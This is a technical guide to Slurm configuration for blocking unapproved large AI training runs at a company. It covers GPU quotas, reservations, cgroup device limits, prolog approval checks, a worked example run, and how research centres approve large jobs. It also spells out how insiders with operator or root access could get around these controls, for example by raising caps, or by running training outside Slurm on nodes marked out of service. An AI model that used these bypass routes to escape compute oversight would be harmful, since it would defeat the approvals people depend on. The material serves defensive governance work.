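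The second protection limits which GPUs a job can use. Slurm lists a job's GPUs in an environment variable called `CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES`, as SchedMD's *Generic Resource (GRES) Scheduling* explains, but a program can ignore that variable. Slurm enforces the allocation with *cgroups*, a Linux feature that restricts what a group of processes may use. The restriction on devices is off by default, according to SchedMD's *cgroup.conf*. Without it, a job that asked for one GPU could use all eight on its node while Slurm counted only one. In the worst case, the vision project could use 4,096 GPUs on a quota of 512 by running 512 one-GPU jobs on separate nodes whose other GPUs were idle.

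The main settings for both protections are:

```
# slurm.conf
ProctrackType=proctrack/cgroup
TaskPlugin=task/cgroup,task/affinity
PrologFlags=Alloc,Contain

# cgroup.conf
ConstrainDevices=yes

# /etc/pam.d/sshd, at the end of the account rules
account required pam_slurm_adopt.so
```

Cgroup limits and the `pam_slurm_adopt` module depend on each other. SchedMD tells sites that use cgroups to add the module so that users can't escape the limits over SSH. An older module, `pam_slurm`, isn't enough. In SchedMD's *Ticket 4122*, a site found that people who logged in to a node could use any GPU on it. SchedMD replied that the site was probably using the older module, which blocks logins to other people's nodes but doesn't restrict GPUs.

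### Checks just before a job starts

A *prolog* is a script that Slurm runs before a job's own work begins. The company could use one to check approvals again when Slurm requeues a job, since the submission script doesn't. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* describes two kinds that suit different checks:

| | `PrologSlurmctld` | `Prolog` |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | slurmctld's machine | each compute node |
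| User it runs as | SlurmUser | normally root |
| When it runs by default | when Slurm allocates the nodes | when the first job step reaches the node |
| What happens if it fails | Slurm requeues a batch job and cancels an interactive one | Slurm takes the node out of service, then requeues and holds the job |

The approval check belongs in `PrologSlurmctld`. Slurm gives that script the job's user, account, comment and number of nodes, which it can compare with the approvals file on the same machine. The script also receives the number of restarts, so it could alert someone to a job that keeps failing. The guide mentions holding a job only for `Prolog`, so a site should test whether a rejected batch job starts and fails again.

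If the same check ran in the nodes' prolog, an expired approval for a 512-node job would make it fail on all 512 nodes. Slurm could then take those nodes, half the cluster, out of service until an administrator restored them.

The nodes' prolog is better for finding work that is already running on a node. It runs outside the job's cgroup, so the device limits don't apply to it, and it could look for processes using GPUs that Slurm lists as free. If it found any, the right response would be to take the node out of service. By default, though, the prolog runs only on nodes that receive a job step. The `Alloc` flag in the settings above makes it run as soon as Slurm allocates the node.

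Both scripts should be short and shouldn't call Slurm commands, since slow prologs delay other jobs. According to CoreWeave's *Overview of Slurm Prolog and Epilog scripts in SUNK*, its customers' scripts are Kubernetes configuration objects, so someone with the right Kubernetes access could remove the approval check without any Slurm privileges.

### People with root on the nodes

All the protections on a node depend on the insider not having root access there. pam_slurm_adopt always admits root, before it reads Slurm's configuration, and a site can also exempt groups of administrators. slurmd has to run as root, so anyone with root can stop it, change the prolog or lift the device limits. They can also start a training program on the GPUs directly.

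A sensible first step is to deny researchers root access on compute nodes, even for debugging, and to keep the exempt groups small. The company can also separate the people who maintain the nodes from those who manage tiers, budgets and approvals. But this separation is weaker than it looks, because the node team can read the shared key. Someone with root on a single compute node could use that key to impersonate an operator and affect the other 1,023 nodes.

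The company therefore needs a way to detect GPU use outside Slurm jobs, which Slurm's own GPU activity figures don't cover. A third team could measure each node's power use from outside the node and compare it with Slurm's list of running jobs. If 256 nodes were drawing full power with no job on them, the comparison would show it within minutes.

An insider on the node team would probably mark those nodes as out of service first, so that Slurm wouldn't send other people's jobs there. A cluster of this size always has some nodes under repair, and a few more might not attract attention. The power readings should therefore include nodes marked as out of service, and someone outside the node team should ask why any of them are busy.

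## One training run under all the controls together

Suppose a company with 2,048 eight-GPU nodes (16,384 GPUs) approves the `atlas` run for 4,096 GPUs over 21 days and applies every control to it at once. The configuration below is an illustration. Several research centres publish policies that resemble parts of it, but none of those policies describes all of it, so a company would have to test the combination itself.

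### The configuration

The company sets up two partitions containing the same nodes. Ordinary jobs go to `train`, which has a low total cap. Approved runs go to `approved`, where every job needs a reservation and each run has its own tier.

| Where | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| slurm.conf | `AccountingStorageEnforce=safe,qos` and `AccountingStorageTRES=gres/gpu` | Enforces the limits and counts GPUs |
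| `train` partition | `QOS=everyone` | Applies the ordinary limits to every job there |
| `approved` partition | `ReqResv=YES` | Refuses jobs without a reservation |
| `everyone` tier | `GrpTRES=gres/gpu=2048`; 256 GPUs each for `MaxTRESPerJob`, `MaxTRESPerUser` and `MaxTRESPerAccount`; `DenyOnLimit` | Caps all unapproved work at an eighth of the cluster |
| Each ordinary account | `GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=20000000`, `TresDecayHalfLife=gres/gpu=0` | Gives each project a yearly budget that doesn't refill by itself |
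| `run2304` tier | `GrpTRES` and `MaxTRESPerJob` of `gres/gpu=4096`; `GrpJobs=1`; `MaxWall=7-00:00:00`; `GrpTRESMins=gres/gpu=137134080`; `DenyOnLimit,NoDecay,RequiresReservation` | Limits the run's size and total GPU time |
| `atlas` account | `qos=run2304 defaultqos=run2304` | Keeps the project's jobs in that tier |
| `run2304` reservation | 520 nodes in `approved` for 25 days from 9 a.m. on 11 January 2027; `Users=ines Accounts=atlas QOS=run2304` | Sets the dates and holds the nodes |
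| Approvals file | `2304 50017 atlas 512 1800262800` | Lets the researcher use 512 nodes until 9 a.m. on 18 January |
| Submission script | Requires a valid approval number above 256 GPUs | Rejects large jobs that nobody approved |
| `PrologSlurmctld` | Checks the approvals file before every start | Covers requeued jobs, which the submission script doesn't see |
| slurmdbd.conf | `DisableCoordDBD` | Stops coordinators from changing limits |
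| Compute nodes | `pam_slurm_adopt` and `ConstrainDevices=yes` | Keep users to the GPUs that Slurm gave them |

The second partition is necessary because Slurm counts a job's GPUs toward both the partition's QOS and the job's own QOS. If `atlas` ran in `train`, its 4,096 GPUs would exceed the 2,048-GPU cap, and every ordinary job would wait until `atlas` finished. With separate partitions, the researcher can also run small debugging jobs under the vision project while the large run continues.

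The submission script needs one addition. `RequiresReservation` accepts any reservation, so the script should check that the tier and the reservation both belong to the approval number:

```lua
local run = "run" .. number
if job.qos ~= run or job.reservation ~= run then
  return refuse("Use the tier and reservation of this approval")
end
```

The script should also block changes to a job's tier, partition and reservation, even after the job has started, because SchedMD notes that users can still make some changes to a running job's reservation.

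An insider limited to 256 GPUs would need 336 days to match the GPU time of the approved run, and one account's yearly budget would run out after 54 days. Eight people using eight accounts could match it in 42 days, but only by taking all the capacity meant for ordinary work. Their colleagues would surely complain.

The low cap wastes GPUs when few approved runs are active. If only `atlas` and ordinary jobs were running, at least 10,240 GPUs, or 62.5% of the cluster, would be idle. The design makes more sense for a company that usually has about three runs of this size in progress.

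### How much to add for restarts

At the failure rate on Meta's RSC-1 cluster, the run would have about 64 interruptions, 50 of them from hardware. If restarting and repeating lost work takes 50 minutes each time, the run would lose about 53 hours. The company adds 54 hours (10.7%) to the planned 504, so the total budget is 4,096 GPUs × 558 hours × 60 minutes = 137,134,080 GPU-minutes.

The reservation needs a larger margin, because time spent waiting for someone to fix a problem uses up the reservation but not the budget. Suppose someone has to fix and resubmit the job after each of the 14 interruptions from other causes, and this takes three hours on average. That adds 42 hours, for a total margin of 96 hours, or four days.

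Both margins could be far too large or far too small. With the faster saves and restarts of Meta's newer clusters, 64 interruptions would use up about nine hours instead of 53. At RSC-1's worst failure rate, hardware faults alone would take 157 hours, and the researcher would have to ask for more time.

To leave an insider less spare GPU time, the approvers could grant only the planned 21 days at first and add 18 hours' worth each Monday if the failures justify it.

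### From approval to expiry

Approval happens outside Slurm. Two people review the request, and a service account then creates the tier, the reservation and the line in the approvals file. Before the start date, an administrator should submit test jobs that each lack one of the three and check that Slurm refuses them all.

On 11 January the researcher submits her first job:

```
sbatch --reservation=run2304 --account=atlas --qos=run2304 \
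       --partition=approved --nodes=512 --gpus-per-node=8 \
       --time=7-00:00:00 --comment=approval=2304 train.sh
```

The submission script first checks the approval number and the names of the tier and reservation. Slurm then checks that she may use both and that the job is within the tier's limits. Before starting the job, Slurm also checks that the budget covers all seven days, or 41,287,680 GPU-minutes.

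That night a node fails. Slurm stops the job and requeues it under the same job ID. The reservation has eight spare nodes, so the job can restart without waiting for a replacement. Slurm 25.11 can also requeue a job at the highest priority after a node problem, as AWS (2026) announced for its managed Slurm service, but this helps little when the run already has reserved nodes.

On this restart, Slurm checks the tier and the budget again, and `PrologSlurmctld` checks the approvals file. According to SchedMD, versions before 25.11.5 could run the requeue code twice when the `PrologSlurmctld` check failed, leaving extra records in the database. Those records would confuse an auditor counting restarts.

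The approval expires on 18 January at 9 a.m., when the researcher is due to submit her second job. Before then, the approvers compare the GPU time used with the progress of the training and, if they are satisfied, extend the approval by a week. If they don't extend it, the script rejects the second job. If she submits early, `GrpJobs=1` keeps the second job waiting until the first one ends.

The approval's weekly expiry prompts a review more reliably than the seven-day job limit, which a job may never reach if each requeue resets its elapsed time. An expired approval would still prevent the next restart.

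On 25 January the researcher asks for 5,120 GPUs, or 640 nodes, to make up for lost time. Slurm can't add nodes to a running job, and the script blocks requests to enlarge a waiting one. If she submits a new 640-node job, the script rejects it because the approval covers only 512 nodes. Even if someone had removed the script, the tier's cap would still reject the job, and the reservation wouldn't have enough nodes for it.

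If the approvers agree to the request, the service account has to change the approvals file, the tier's two GPU caps and the reservation's node count. Forgetting any of these changes would block the job, which is inconvenient but safe. The budget can stay the same if training speeds up in proportion to the GPUs, because the seven days of remaining work would then take 5.6 days and use the same GPU time.

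Suppose the approvers refuse and the run stays at 4,096 GPUs. From about 29 January, a seven-day job no longer fits in either the reservation or the remaining budget. If a node fails after that and Slurm requeues the job with a new seven-day limit, the job will wait even though almost a week of GPU time is left. The researcher can get it running again by shortening its time limit, but there may be nobody awake to do that. For the last week, she should submit two-day jobs.

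She should also cancel any job that is too long for the budget. NCSA's *Running Jobs*, a guide from an American supercomputing centre, warns that such a job can delay other jobs from the same project that would fit. At NCSA, the project leader then has to request a larger allocation. In the company, that request would go to the approvers.

The reservation ends at 9 a.m. on 5 February. Slurm then cancels any job still running, and the company's cleanup program cancels waiting jobs and removes the tier from `atlas`. The approval also lapses unless someone extends it.

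If the run finishes early, say on 2 February, the researcher could use the remaining budget until the reservation ends. The approvers should therefore close the run as soon as she reports that the model is ready.

### Who could still start an unapproved run

The outcome depends on the person's privileges. In this table, an unapproved run means one that uses more than 256 GPUs at once:

| Person | What the configuration does | Reason |
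|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher | Prevents it | She can't change the limits, and a larger run needs an approval, a tier and a reservation that only others can issue |
| Coordinator | Prevents it | `DisableCoordDBD` removes the power to change limits, and the design doesn't rely on holds that a coordinator might release |
| Operator | Only records it | An operator can raise the total cap and run many smaller jobs, which the script accepts one at a time, but the transaction list shows the change |
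| Someone with root | Neither | Root on slurmctld's machine can change the script and its records, and root on a compute node can start training without Slurm |

The first two rows assume that the company has installed the fixes for the coordinator and MUNGE flaws and replaced any key that someone might have copied. They also assume that ordinary researchers can't pool their allowances without being noticed.

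An administrator who changes a single job can leave less evidence than the operator in the table. In SchedMD's *Ticket 17452*, an engineer submitted a one-hour job to a partition with a one-hour limit. An ordinary user couldn't extend it to two hours, but a user with administrator rights could with the same command. The partition's limit stayed at one hour, so an auditor who looked only at the settings would find nothing wrong.

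Even together, the controls do not check whether the running program is the one the company approved. If the researcher switched to a different model, Slurm would still record the jobs as part of `run2304`.

The company needs three measures outside Slurm to make the approvals harder to bypass:

- Separate teams should maintain the nodes, manage Slurm's limits and keep the approvals list.
- Two people should review every change to the configuration, the script and the tiers before a service account applies it.
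- Slurm's logs should go to storage that the cluster's administrators can't alter, and AWS now offers scheduler audit logs and can send slurmdbd's logs to its separate storage service.

These measures protect the approval records, but they don't identify the model. To identify it, someone has to examine the code before the run or the results afterwards.

### How research centres approve large jobs

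LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, has the closest published match to per-run approval. Its ordinary GPU partition allows jobs to use up to 1,024 nodes for up to two days, according to LUMI's *Slurm partitions*. Users must apply for a slot to use all 2,916 nodes in the full-machine GPU partition. The slot lasts at most six hours and is normally on the last Sunday of the month.

LUMI's *Full machine runs* asks for a proposal of at most one page that names the people and the code, describes the number, size and length of the jobs, and shows that everything is ready. If LUMI accepts the proposal, the jobs have to specify a reservation, and the users write a short summary afterwards. LUMI is approving a particular piece of work, but the application is meant to show that the users won't waste the slot. The instructions don't mention any check that users run the code they named.

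LUMI's threshold also applies only to single jobs. The published limits let a user run up to 200 jobs at once in the ordinary partition, with no stated cap on their combined size. A user could run two 1,024-node jobs without an application, and together they would occupy 70% of the nodes in the full-machine partition. That is reasonable on a shared machine, but the company's total cap is meant to prevent it.

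The Slurm settings on Stanford's Marlowe cluster are closer to the design. *SLURM on Marlowe* lists a `batch` partition that allows 16 nodes for two days and a `hero` partition that allows 31 nodes for 30 days. To use `hero`, a project needs a separate account with its own GPU-hours and access to a `large` QOS. According to *Apply for access to Marlowe*, large projects get access for one cycle of about 12 weeks and then have to apply again.

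The applications require technical detail that an AI company's approvers would find useful. Stanford's *Project application guide* calls for links to the code where available, instructions for running it, and the expected job lengths, GPU use and checkpointing. Large projects also need strong evidence that their code works well at scale. But Stanford approves the project rather than each job, so its members can start many different jobs during the cycle without another decision.

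CSC, Finland's national computing centre, lets projects start before it reviews them. According to CSC's *How to get access to Roihu large and gpularge partitions*, a project manager clicks a button and immediately gets 30 days of trial access. The project then has to show at least 75% parallel efficiency, which means doubling the number of nodes makes the program at least 1.5 times as fast. CSC's experts evaluate the results before granting production access. The trial is a good way to measure efficiency, but an insider might need only those 30 days to complete a training run.

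Some centres involve managers in unusual requests. LLNL, the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, says users must justify "non routine" runs by their priority to the programme. It usually schedules runs that may take over a whole machine for a weekend, from Friday afternoon to Monday morning, and requires management approval for any other time. At a much smaller scale, Augusta University's *SLURM Workload Manager* tells users to email project details and an expected runtime before reserving the university's high-memory AI queue for up to ten days. The university grants requests according to availability and priority.

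Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, has low ordinary limits like the company's. Its *Cluster Usage Policies* cap each user at 16 GPUs and each account at 96 across four partitions. A separate partition is exempt from the caps because higher-priority work can interrupt jobs there, and the institute encourages people to use it for large jobs before requesting a reservation. At the company, such an exemption would defeat the approval rule, because an insider could run a large training job there without approval by saving the model often and tolerating the interruptions.

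The Kempner Institute's rules for reservations are stricter. Under its guidelines for the 2024–25 academic year, a committee decides each request and can change the dates, length or number of GPUs (Kempner Institute, 2024). The institute can cancel a reservation if the project uses the GPUs for anything other than the goals in its proposal. In a 2026 awards programme, the institute offered projects up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days.

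The 2024 guidelines also require projects with special reservations to release their model weights, code and data through the institute once the results are ready. The purpose is open science, but an AI company could similarly require its researchers to give the approvers the finished model, its code and its training logs. The approvers could then check that the approved model exists and that its training plausibly needed the GPU time Slurm recorded. They might still miss a second model trained within the margin for restarts.
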